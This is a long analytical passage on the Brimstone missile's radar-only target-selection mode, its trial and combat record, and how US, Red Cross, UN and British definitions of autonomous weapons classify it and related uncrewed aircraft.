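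Of the five trials, the 2013 boat trial came closest to testing target selection, and it is the only one whose published result mentions anything the missiles were supposed to leave alone. The testers launched the missiles from a fixed platform with one button press. Think Defence quotes MBDA's claim that the missiles destroyed three vessels, one of them moving, inside a "kill box" and did no damage to neutral vessels nearby. However, MBDA's wording suggests that the neutral vessels were outside the box. If so, the search area protected them, and the radar may never have had to tell a neutral boat from a hostile one.

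Three shots are also very few. A missile with only a 75 per cent chance of success per shot would still have about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding in all three (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

In 2016 the testers fired some shots using radar alone and others using the laser as well. For some of the laser shots, a person on the ground held the laser. CSIS attributes the one miss to a very short range, which left the missile too little time to acquire its target. There is no public hit rate for the radar-only shots alone.

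### The 98 per cent figure from Libya

CSIS credits Brimstone with a hit rate of over 98 per cent in Libya, citing evidence that Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Dalton gave to Members of Parliament in 2012. The figure provides little information about autonomous selection.

Most of these shots were laser-guided. According to the ministry's story about Sebha, crews on earlier missions over Libya and Afghanistan had fired Brimstones individually, using laser guidance. In July 2011, for example, an RAF crew used a single dual-mode missile to destroy a T-55 tank sheltering in an alleyway, without damaging the buildings around it. A person had decided to attack that tank, so the missile was not choosing between it and anything else.

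CSIS quotes Dalton as saying that the missile "did exactly what we expected". A missile that finds no target and destroys itself also does what its designers expected, so his statement doesn't necessarily mean that the missile hit a target. If the RAF fired 150 Brimstones in Libya, a number chosen only for illustration, Dalton's 98 per cent success rate would allow three failures in the whole campaign. Yet at Sebha alone there were 14 or 15 more missiles than burning vehicles. Either Dalton's figure left out Sebha, or it counted as successes many missiles that set nothing visibly on fire.

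The RAF later used Brimstone heavily against the Islamic State group. It used 230 of the missiles in Iraq and Syria between November 2014 and September 2016, according to a parliamentary answer cited by Think Defence. *Commander's Reflections*, by the last two Tornado squadron commanders, Bressani and Heeps, describes the Brimstones in that campaign as dual-mode missiles. Crews can set these missiles to radar-only, so the type alone does not prove that they always used the laser. But much of the fighting was in cities, where the radar-only mode would have been hardest to justify, and there is no public record of the RAF using it there.

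### Ukraine

Since 2022 Ukraine has been fighting a war closer to the one Brimstone was designed for. Reports of Ukrainian forces using the missile began in May 2022, and in July the British government confirmed that it had supplied the standard and maritime versions. Ukrainian crews fired them from trucks. Britain promised another 600 missiles in January 2023.

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, said Brimstone was the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the war in Ukraine so far. In remarks to *The Telegraph*, published in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, he said that the missiles can find and kill tanks or other vehicles in a "target grid" set by their operators. This matches the RAF's description of indirect attack. Bronk also said that the missiles communicate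 with one another to avoid hitting the same target. That is probably a simplification, because the RAF's missiles divide the targets by a rule set before launch.

Bronk was describing what the missile can do, but it is much less clear how Ukrainian crews have used it. According to RUSI, experts believed that Britain had sent the first variant. If they were right, those missiles had no laser seeker, and every shot relied on the radar. Radar guidance would also suit a truck crew several kilometres behind the front, since a laser would need a soldier or a drone within sight of the target. By October 2022, however, Britain was also delivering Brimstone 2, which has both seekers.

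Even in a radar-only shot, either a person or the missile may have chosen the target. A drone operator may have watched a tank drive into a wood and passed its position to the truck, or a commander may have sent a missile to a road where tanks often passed. Videos of launches and explosions don't show which happened. Ukrainian forces have probably fired more Brimstones in radar-only mode than the RAF has, and some of those missiles may well have searched for vehicles that nobody had seen, but no confirmed example has been published.

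Britain gave Ukraine Brimstone missiles, which can pick out their own targets, for use in a war in which both sides drive the same types of tank. The government evidently trusted Ukrainian commanders to choose suitable search areas, or thought the need outweighed the risk.

### Clearance on Protector

The Ministry of Defence told Parliament on 19 October 2026 that Protector had been cleared to use Brimstone 3, and said it had reviewed the trial data. Think Defence says Protector can carry up to 18 of the missiles. MBDA says Brimstone meets all the Protector programme's requirements.

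The ministry did not say which guidance modes the clearance covers. Before a clearance of this kind, testers normally have to show that the aircraft can carry and release the weapon safely and that the two work together, but they don't have to settle when a commander should let the missile choose its target. Protector's crew can watch a target through the aircraft's cameras and mark it with a laser, so they have less reason to use radar-only mode than a Tornado crew hurrying past air defences. The clearance is good evidence that Britain accepts Brimstone on an aircraft with nobody on board, but so far it does not show whether the crew or the missile would pick the target.

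### What kind of acceptance this is

A government can accept a weapon by buying it, clearing it for service, using it, or deciding after open debate that its use is right. Brimstone's autonomous mode has gained much more acceptance in some of these ways than in others.

The evidence is strongest for procurement. The ministry asked for autonomy in writing, paid for it and kept it. Think Defence observes that every new version has added capabilities and removed none. Spain and Germany have since chosen Brimstone 3 for their Typhoons. But buyers get all three modes in one missile, so a purchase doesn't show that they wanted the autonomous one, and keeping an old mode in the software costs very little.

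The original missile reached full operational capability in December 2005, when radar guidance was the only kind it had.

The record of use is thin, with only one publicly confirmed RAF attack in more than twenty years. A defender of the precedent could answer that the RAF rarely met the massed armour the mode is meant for, and used the mode when it did. That is a fair point about Iraq and Afghanistan, but it is less convincing about Libya, where, according to Ritchie, coalition aircraft had already destroyed 176 main battle tanks and 108 other armoured vehicles by mid-April 2011. RAF crews attacked armour there for almost six months before anyone fired a radar-only missile. The target was then a large group that NATO had already located in enemy-held territory.

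There has been even less public deliberation. The parliamentary answers about Brimstone that Think Defence reproduces or cites, from 2002 to 2026, deal with costs, delays, quantities, deliveries and service dates. The Lords committee that heard Durrant-Whyte discussed autonomy in missiles, but only in 2023, eighteen years after Brimstone entered service. A witness also told the committee that modern missiles are autonomous, but this is less than the government telling Parliament that a missile may choose which vehicle to destroy, and under what conditions.

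## What it means to select a target

People who plan an attack may choose an individual object ("that tank"), a group ("that column"), a type of object within an area ("any tank in the valley"), or only a mission ("whatever is holding up the brigade"). How far the missile selects its own target depends on which of these descriptions the pilot could give just before launch.

A pilot who specifies a particular tank leaves the missile very little to select. If the missile hits a different tank fifty metres away, it has hit the wrong target, even if that tank is equally hostile.

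The claim is partly true when a person has chosen "that column". The missiles' counting rule determines which vehicle each one hits, but the person has already decided to attack the armoured vehicles in the column, so any of them is a valid target. A missile hits the wrong target only if it hits a lorry or something outside the column.

If the instruction is "any tank in the valley", the missile selects the target in a stronger sense, because the pilot has no particular tank in mind. The missile may mistake a tractor for a tank, but any tank it hits in the valley fits the instruction. People have chosen the kind of object, the place and the time of launch, and the missile selects which object to hit.

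A machine sent to attack "whatever is holding up the brigade" would also have to work out what kind of object to attack, such as tanks, a battery of guns or the bridge that the enemy uses for supplies. Brimstone can't do this, because people specify what it may attack through the target library and the settings. Someone who objects only to machines that decide what counts as a target can therefore accept Brimstone's use without accepting such machines.

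### How people and missiles share the selection

One reply to the argument from precedent was that the pilot in the valley attack selects the target by setting the area and the kind of vehicle, and the missile only carries out that selection. Military practice gives this some support. Sari (2026), in the legal working paper *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that to select is to choose among alternatives, and that armed forces do so in many stages. NATO's governing council decides which sets of targets its forces may consider. Staff then locate candidates, check the intelligence on them, review whether an attack would be lawful and rank the rest. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the one their superiors approved. Each stage removes candidates, and a missile takes over only near the end.

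Sari concludes that selection is never fully automatic, even in an autonomous weapon. People decide to attack tanks, build the profile of a tank and set how closely an object must match it. The weapon then determines whether a particular object fits, which nobody can do in advance for an object they haven't seen. In a shorter version of the argument, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari notes that a rocket launcher may be a lawful target, but this doesn't settle whether a sensor has just detected a launcher or an ice-cream van.

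The pilot and the missile both selected something, and the pilot's selection does not negate the missile's. The missile's selection determines which tank crew dies, or whether a farmer dies because a tractor looked like a personnel carrier on radar.

Some weapons do more of this work than others. Sari's main example is Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack). A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It detects radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. In one mode, SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon, learns before the strike what types of target look like, then compares them with the view from its camera. Its users decide in advance whether it may go on to a secondary target.

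The American HARM missile also homes in on radar signals, but when a crew fires it at a radar that people have already identified, Sari counts it as improving its own aim, not as selecting a target. Sari treats missiles that lock on after launch the same way, as long as the crew has a particular target in mind. If the crew widens the settings so that the seeker may accept any member of a class within a search area, the missile starts to resemble Harpy. The difference is in the task the crew sets, and the seeker may be identical in both cases.

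### Directive 3000.09

The best-known official definition of an autonomous weapon system is in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers any system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive therefore treats "that tank" and "that column" alike, because an operator has selected both. "Any tank in the valley" describes a type of object and a place, which is not a specific group on any natural reading.

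Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify because the crew can't be certain what the seeker will find when it switches on. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that only operator-selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket". The basket is the area in which the active seeker can pick up a target.

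Suppose a crew sights a lone tank on a desert road and fires a radar-only Brimstone at it from 7 km away. The missile arrives in about 15 seconds, during which a tank driving at 40 km/h covers less than 200 metres. If the crew can see no other vehicle for a kilometre around and confines the search to that stretch of road, it can be fairly sure which tank the missile will find, and the attack is semi-autonomous. If the crew then fires an identical missile over a ridge into a valley where there may be tanks, it has used no tactic to single out a target, and the missile is acting as an autonomous weapon.

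The classification thus depends on both the device and its use. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, explained that the definitions focus on whether people can "rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets". In the desert the crew relies on the missile to find a tank they have already chosen, whereas in the valley they rely on it to find one they haven't chosen. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise describes the definitions as based on the operator's role rather than the weapon's sophistication.

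Approval still depends on what the weapon is designed to do. The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode designed to work autonomously. A new American missile with a setting like Brimstone's indirect attack would presumably need the review, even if crews mostly fired it at tanks they could see.

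The current text dates from January 2023. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed that as the latest update. Lundgren and Wood's philosophical paper *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) still quoted the 2023 definition in a draft dated 3 November, so it was very probably in force at the start of December. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate would put almost the same description of a semi-autonomous weapon into law.

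A sceptic could call the clause on lock-on after launch a convenient exemption, because it keeps a large class of missiles out of the category that needs senior review by assuming that crews will use them carefully. The directive gives no figure for how probable it must be that only selected targets are in the basket, and the armed service that wants the missile also writes the tactics. Outsiders can't check what a pilot knew about a road at the moment of launch, though they could in principle examine the seeker. If a second tank drives into the basket, the missile will treat it as it would treat a tank that nobody had seen.

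A defender of the clause can answer that a test based on hardware alone would be worse. It would treat the shot at the lone tank and the blind shot over the ridge alike, although a person saw and chose the target only in the first case. People who object to machines selecting targets are objecting to the shot over the ridge. The clause doesn't excuse that shot, because it covers a missile only when an operator has selected the targets.

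This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, but not the complaint that nobody outside the military can check it. The clause describes a real difference between attacks, but it is a fairly weak safeguard because it relies on an unstated probability and on tactics that the public mostly can't see.

### The Red Cross and the Geneva expert group

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a shorter definition. In a 2026 paper quoted by Sari, it describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". This definition has no semi-autonomous category and no clause on lock-on after launch, so whether a missile counts as autonomous depends largely on what "select" means.

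In 2015 the ICRC said that selecting a target meant searching for or detecting, identifying and tracking it. Read literally, this would cover a radar-only Brimstone fired at a tank the pilot had already sighted, because the missile does all of these things in flight. It would also cover many ordinary homing missiles. The ICRC probably doesn't mean to go that far, and Sari notes that it has not used this wording consistently. In its 2026 paper, it asks users to satisfy themselves, when they activate a weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. That concern is about weapons whose users don't know what they will hit, whereas a pilot looking at a lone tank does know.

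Governments have discussed a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines and booby-traps. Their Group of Governmental Experts finished a three-year round of work in September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, dates the group's adoption of its report to 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of 5 September. Both are probably right, since the chair had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps a meeting on the same date after midnight.

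According to Lundgren and Wood, the report uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening. The group dropped "identify" from the definition in May 2025 and restored it in December.

Two qualifications to this wording matter more for Brimstone than the verbs do. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the group's draft, stated that a weapon can still be autonomous when a human operator has set its target parameters. The valley missile can therefore still be autonomous even if its pilot specifies tanks. In March 2026 the group added an exclusion, which by June covered attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out determine "the specific target or group of targets". In August the chair proposed adding "specific" before "group" as well. Nigeria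 was among the supporters, according to a United Nations transcript.

Without that extra word, a government could have called all the tanks in a valley a group. The chair ruled this out in a statement before the report was adopted, according to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript. The chair said that the people responsible for the attack must determine the group of targets themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category does not count if the weapon determines which objects fall within it. When the chair invited comments, only Turkey's delegate spoke, and did not dispute this reading. On the chair's account, then, the UN text distinguishes a particular column of tanks from any tank in the valley, much as the American directive does.

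The same statement contains a tension. The chair said that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. But Brimstone can always pick out a tank by itself, even when the pilot has already picked one, so if capability alone decided the matter, it would be an autonomous weapon in every attack. The exclusion makes sense only if the classification can change from one attack to the next, which is how the June wording reads. The question in the full title of the EJIL: Talk! post, "Consensus Without Agreement?", is a fair one on this point.

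The text is also not binding. The chair called it a working characterisation, and Turkey stated for the record that it understood the text as merely descriptive. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, considered the final report "significantly watered down".

### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's member states took up the report at their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not settle what it will contain or whether it will be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty or to ban any weapon.

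*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported from Geneva that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". States could still adopt the eventual text as a binding protocol, but because they decide by consensus, any one government could block it. The United States was among the states that opposed a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Nearly 100 of the convention's 128 member states had spoken in favour of such negotiations. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave Stop Killer Robots' own count halfway through the week.

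The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. Both can be right, because governments have promised for the first time to draft a text but have not promised to make it law. No treaty currently defines an autonomous weapon, so a government can say that Brimstone is not one without contradicting an agreed definition.

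### Britain's refusal to adopt a definition

Britain, which developed Brimstone, has no official definition of autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the government to adopt two. Under the first, a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further intervention by an operator. The second covers partially autonomous weapons, which have varying degrees of autonomy in functions such as identification and interception.

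The UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) rejected both of the committee's definitions. Ministers feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. They considered such a treaty a threat to British defence interests, particularly given Russia's war in Ukraine. They also argued that a definition alone could not settle whether a weapon complies with the law. They further objected that the committee's wording was based on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it. A ban might then cover a weapon that its users had prevented from acting autonomously, because of its "underlying system potential".

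Brimstone shows that the objection about potential has some merit, though there is no sign that ministers had it in mind. A dual-mode Brimstone can identify, select and engage a tank using its radar alone. Under the committee's wording, it is therefore fully autonomous even while a soldier holds a laser spot on the target. An exclusion like the one the UN group later adopted would have avoided this odd result.

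The fear of a treaty is a weaker reason not to define the term. It has no bearing on whether the definitions are accurate. The United States has published its definition for years and still opposed a negotiating mandate in November, which suggests that defining a weapon does not commit a government to banning it. In the same response, the government said that it opposes autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, but nobody can tell which weapons that promise covers unless the term is defined.

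British officials have used these words much more narrowly than the Lords committee did. A 2017 doctrine publication reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. In 2018 Britain told the UN group that Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can detect a target using parameters a person has set, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. In that sense, the missile in the valley only detects its tank, so owning it does not mean Britain has accepted machine target selection.

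The Ministry of Defence has since replaced the 2017 document with a less strict one. Lundgren and Wood quote this 2022 version as stating that Britain "does not possess armed autonomous aircraft systems" and has no intention of developing them. The RAF had Brimstone in service when the ministry made that statement, which counts against the idea that Britain accepted a general principle when it bought the missile. But it is hard to know how much the statement rules out, because "autonomous" has no official meaning.

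### Definitions that are too wide or too demanding

Lundgren and Wood use the 2017 British wording as an example of a definition so demanding that it covers almost nothing. They suspect that the wording served a political aim, because it let the government reject autonomous weapons without giving any up. They think a basic definition should not rule out in advance the existence of the thing it defines.

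Lundgren and Wood's main example of a demanding definition comes from Taddeo and Blanchard, who in 2022 defined an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a true agent can bear responsibility, which no machine can. They also argue that a weapon that could rewrite its own rules would be too unpredictable to test and would therefore be illegal from the start. This second criticism is less convincing because Taddeo and Blanchard's definition doesn't require that ability. They wrote only that such a weapon "may also" have it.

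Lundgren and Wood say the American and Red Cross definitions have the opposite fault: they cover too much. Missile interceptors and anti-radar missiles have met them for decades, and Lundgren and Wood think landmines do too. (Sari disagrees about mines, since a mine reacts to whatever sets it off without comparing it to anything.) Lundgren and Wood add that the wording would admit combat dogs, and even a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. Nobody in Geneva is confused about dogs or chatbots, but the breadth is a real problem, because a definition can cover both a ship's gun shooting at missiles and an armed drone hunting for vehicles without giving any reason to treat them alike.

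One proposed definition of an autonomous weapon system is deliberately broad, so that people can add the details their purpose requires. It covers any machine-based weapon system that, if it is working properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". Someone drafting a rule might then specify which functions are autonomous, or whether the weapon attacks people or equipment.

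Separating the label "autonomous weapon" from the details that might justify different treatment works quite well for comparing a missile with a wingman. Both are autonomous weapons under the base definition, but that does little to settle whether they should be treated differently. Lundgren and Wood say that their list of suggested additions to the definition is incomplete. It leaves out the details most needed for self-guiding missiles: the size of the search area, how long the search lasts and whether a person has chosen a particular group of targets.

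### Five attacks under six definitions

The table shows whether the weapon counts as autonomous under each definition in five kinds of attack. These classifications are based on the published wording, and no government or court has ruled on these cases. The table has no row for the British government's current position because it currently has no definition.

| Definition | Laser-guided Brimstone | Radar-only Brimstone at a sighted tank | Salvo at an observed column | Missile sent where tanks are only suspected | Loitering anti-radar weapon |
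|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | No, if tactics keep other targets out of the seeker's view | No | Yes | Yes |
| Red Cross | No | Probably not; yes on a literal reading of the 2015 explanation | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| UN expert group, 2026 | No | No | No, on the chair's reading | Yes | Yes |
| Lords committee, "fully autonomous" (rejected) | Yes, because the missile also has a radar-only mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
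| Lundgren and Wood, base definition | Yes, for the same reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British doctrine of 2017 (superseded) | No | No | No | No | No |

The definitions agree most about the missile sent to look for suspected tanks, which only the abandoned British doctrine excludes. The first premise of the argument from precedent therefore holds for this kind of attack. When Brimstone searches ground where nobody has found a target, it selects one in the sense that most governments and campaigners now use.

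They agree about the loitering anti-radar weapon too, provided that its crew has sent it to search for a radar and not to destroy one they have already located. It is less clear whether the weapon is "lethal". The UN text requires only that a weapon be capable of causing loss of life, and one that blows up a radar station can easily kill the people working there. Lundgren and Wood would prefer to call a weapon lethal only if its designers meant it to be. On that view, someone could exclude Harpy from the lethal category by describing it as a weapon against equipment.

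Definitions based on capability treat the laser-guided Brimstone differently from those that take account of use. The Lords committee's wording and the base definition depend on what the system can do, so both cover the dual-mode Brimstone, which can always search for targets itself, as well as the original radar-only version. Under the American and UN texts, a commander can keep Brimstone out of the category by using it only on targets that a person has chosen. Inspectors could apply a capability test without watching every attack, but the test would put a missile in the regulated category even when it is used under the closest human supervision.

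The column is the most awkward case for anyone who cites the missile's record as a precedent. Under the American directive, an operator who selects a specific group has selected the targets, even if no one has matched missiles to vehicles. The UN chair's example of an identified formation leads to the same answer. The answer is less certain under the Red Cross formula, because people chose the column but each missile detected, identified and tracked a vehicle that nobody had assigned to it.

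At Sebha, the only publicly confirmed RAF attack in radar-only mode, people had probably found the group of vehicles before the aircraft fired. If so, people selected the targets under the American and UN texts. The attack would count as machine target selection only under the broader reading of the Red Cross formula or a definition based on capability. But a definition based on capability would also include every laser-guided Brimstone shot in Afghanistan, even those in which a person held the laser on the target until impact.

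## Where a missile ends and an uncrewed aircraft begins

The American, Red Cross and United Nations definitions cover weapon systems of any form, so they apply equally to a missile or an aircraft that selects a tank as its target. Armed forces, however, buy, store and count missiles as ammunition. The argument from precedent therefore has to show that what is accepted for ammunition also applies to aircraft, which is easy if the two differ only in name.

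### Features that are supposed to separate them

People usually distinguish missiles from uncrewed aircraft by six features. A missile destroys itself when it attacks, whereas an uncrewed aircraft can land and fly again. The aircraft can also loiter over an area, turn back when recalled, carry and release weapons, and attack more than once. Brimstone and a recoverable wingman differ on all six, but many systems have some features of each.

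SPEAR differs slightly from the pattern because the crew can call off an attack over the data link. This is not quite recall, because the missile can't land and is lost either way.

SPEAR-EW, an electronic-warfare version, is one of two prospective variants that Hughes described; the other is a glider. In MBDA's design, a radar jammer replaces the warhead. The missile flies towards enemy air defences, jams their radars and crashes when its fuel runs out. It can be used only once, like a missile, but it can act against several radars in one flight, like an aircraft. The RAF already has an aircraft that does similar work. StormShroud, a small propeller drone introduced in 2025, jams radars to protect fighter pilots and can land afterwards. Neither MBDA nor the Ministry of Defence appears to have announced a service date for SPEAR-EW.

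MBDA's Orchestrike, the planned software that lets missiles share information in flight, would give a group of missiles some of the flexibility of an aircraft formation. According to Aviation Week's *Spear 3 Missile Will Be MBDA's First Collaborative Orchestrike Weapon* (2024), the missiles could reassign a priority target if the enemy shot one of them down, fly around air defences, and arrive together. An MBDA spokesperson quoted in Airforce Technology's *Orchestrike AI unveiled for the first time on SPEAR cruise missile* suggested that they could do this until about 20 seconds before impact. A missile flying at 250 metres per second would then be about 5 km from its target. MBDA says a human operator stays in the loop, but an operator who wanted to veto a change that late would have about 20 seconds to notice it, understand it and send the abort.

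Loitering munitions can stay in the air for a long time, like an aircraft, but are destroyed when they strike, like a missile. More than ten countries operate Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for radars, according to the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*. Its successor, Harop, adds visual and infrared sensors. Many other loitering munitions still need a person to select the target, but the article calls them "essentially a software upgrade away from autonomy". A few types, such as the Israeli quadcopter Rotem, can fly back and land if the operator calls off the attack.

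European remote carriers were meant to cover the range from missile to aircraft. MBDA proposed small, expendable ones that a fighter could carry. Airbus worked on larger ones. In 2022 it released a drone, standing in for a remote carrier, from an A400M transport aircraft, and an operator on the ground then landed it. Both companies intended this work for FCAS. Since France and Germany dropped the joint fighter in June 2026, it has been unclear which carriers anyone will buy.

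The RAF sorts its "autonomous collaborative platforms" by how readily commanders would accept losing them. Tier 1 aircraft are disposable after one or a few missions, Tier 2 aircraft should return but are cheap enough to risk, and Tier 3 aircraft are too valuable to lose lightly. The RAF's strategy aims to "make combat loss, whilst undesirable, acceptable", as quoted by UK Defence Journal. *An Overview of British Drone and Drone Development Programmes* (2025), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, lists strikes on ground targets among the planned tasks. Drone Wars UK also reported that the Ministry of Defence had funded some work on the two lower tiers but put off Tier 3, the true wingman, until its Defence Investment Plan. *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the plan, published in June 2026, includes £5 billion over four years for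 drones and autonomous systems. The total covers all the armed forces, so it does not show whether the RAF will get a Tier 3 wingman.

Australia is further along. In December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, after the crew of another aircraft authorised the shot.

| System | Lost in use | Can land and fly again | Can loiter | Crew can call off an attack | Carries separate weapons | Can act against several targets |
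|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone, radar-only | Yes | No | No | Probably not | No | No |
| SPEAR | Yes | No | Not advertised | Yes, while the link works | No | No |
| SPEAR with Orchestrike | Yes | No | Not advertised | Yes, while the link works | No | No, but it can switch targets |
| SPEAR-EW | Yes | No | Probably | Probably | No | Yes, by jamming |
| Loitering munition | Yes, if it attacks | A few types | Yes | Many types | No | No |
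| Expendable remote carrier or RAF Tier 1 aircraft | Usually | Seldom | Depends on design | Probably | Depends on design | Yes, if it jams or scouts |
| StormShroud | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by jamming |
| Recoverable wingman | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the link works | Yes, if armed | Yes |

One version of the Tomahawk, an older American cruise missile, carried packages of bomblets and could drop them on several targets along its route. So even carrying separate weapons, the firmest-looking dividing line in the table, doesn't always distinguish an uncrewed aircraft from a missile. Cost and storage don't either. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) raised the idea of treating uncrewed aircraft as "boxed rounds", which would stay in store like ammunition while crews trained on simulators.

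The features tend to occur together, so "missile" and "aircraft" are useful words for most purposes. But none of the features in the table covers how a machine recognises a tank or who chose the tank as a target.

### British doctrine on armed autonomous aircraft

The 2011 doctrine note defined an unmanned aircraft as "normally recoverable" and excluded any system designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not designed to come back. Brimstone is plainly a missile on this test. SPEAR-EW fits neither category, because it has no warhead to deliver but nobody expects it back. The preface's first example of an early unmanned aircraft also contradicts the definition, since it is Fritz X, a German glide bomb of the Second World War.

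The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Air Power* (2022) no longer uses recovery as a test of what counts as an uncrewed aircraft. Its definition allows uncrewed aircraft to be "expendable or recoverable" and to carry lethal payloads. It still excludes cruise missiles but does not explain how they differ from an expendable aircraft with a warhead, so a one-way attack drone could be classed as either.

The same publication contains Britain's promise not to develop armed autonomous aircraft. When Britain made that promise, the RAF had Brimstone missiles in service that could search for targets themselves. The ministry could reconcile the promise with the missiles in two ways, with very different consequences for a wingman.

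It could answer that Brimstone is not an aircraft. The promise would then not cover missiles but would still forbid a wingman that selects its own targets.

Or it could answer that Brimstone is not autonomous. *UK Air Power* uses NATO's definitions, in which an automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous one works out its own course of action, which may be unpredictable. The publication also allows weapons to operate in "automatic modes" as long as a person sets appropriate parameters. A missile that compares echoes with a library inside a search area set by its crew fits that description fairly well. But a wingman with the same library and search area would fit it too, so the promise would not forbid that wingman.

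The publication does not choose between these answers. Anyone who cites it as proof that Britain treats missiles and aircraft differently is relying on the first answer, but the sentence about automatic modes suggests the second.

The doctrine still appears to be in force. The ministry's web page for *UK Air Power (JDP 0-30)* carried no withdrawal notice in June 2026, and its last recorded change was a grammar correction in November 2022. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* notes that the ministry continues to deny any intention of developing "a fully autonomous weapon". But *UK Air Power* describes fully autonomous weapons as systems with "no human involvement at all", so the denial would not cover a wingman whose pilot had picked the valley.

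### Treaty and export categories

Treaties have drawn the line elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to target selection. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned those that delivered weapons. Read literally, that definition covers a large armed drone, and Russia later accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its drones. The United States replied that drones are reusable, whereas a missile is a one-way system. The two governments had not settled the dispute when the treaty ended in 2019.

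The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), also from 1987, is a voluntary arrangement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles that could carry nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its strictest class, Category I, includes any uncrewed aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, armed or not. Governments are supposed to apply a strong presumption of refusal to such exports. A big unarmed reconnaissance drone can therefore face tighter limits than Brimstone, which can pick out a tank by itself but has a small warhead and a short range.

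The United States has moved this line twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In 2020 it began treating some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 km/h as Category II, which is more lenient. This could help a slow propeller drone, but not a jet wingman that is big enough for Category I and flies at 900 km/h. On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review requests to export uncrewed aircraft case by case, much as it does for crewed fighters.

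Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, called this a unilateral reinterpretation. The regime's text did not change, and the other members did not have to follow. The State Department cited reliable deliveries to foreign partners and American competitiveness, and an unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would otherwise cede the market to Turkey and China. Tom Karako, who directs a missile defence project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gave a simpler justification in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), saying that the new policy treats all uncrewed aircraft as aircraft and that this is what they are.

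Karako is right about that, but the drones were just as much aircraft in 1987. The harm that exporters worried about had changed. Exporters worried about nuclear delivery have good reason to ask how far a vehicle can carry half a tonne, and much less reason to ask whether it lands again or who picks its targets. So the older classification and the American decision to class a wingman with fighters are both poor evidence of whether a wingman differs morally from a missile.

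Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, also made an argument from precedent about the change. He warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise relaxing them later for conventionally armed missiles.

### Horowitz's three levels

A distinction based on what the machine does would be more useful. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who had worked for the Department of Defense, proposed one in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016). He divided autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems. An autonomous platform is a ship or aircraft that selects targets and fires munitions at them. An autonomous operational system would replace a commander's planning staff and might decide whether to attack.

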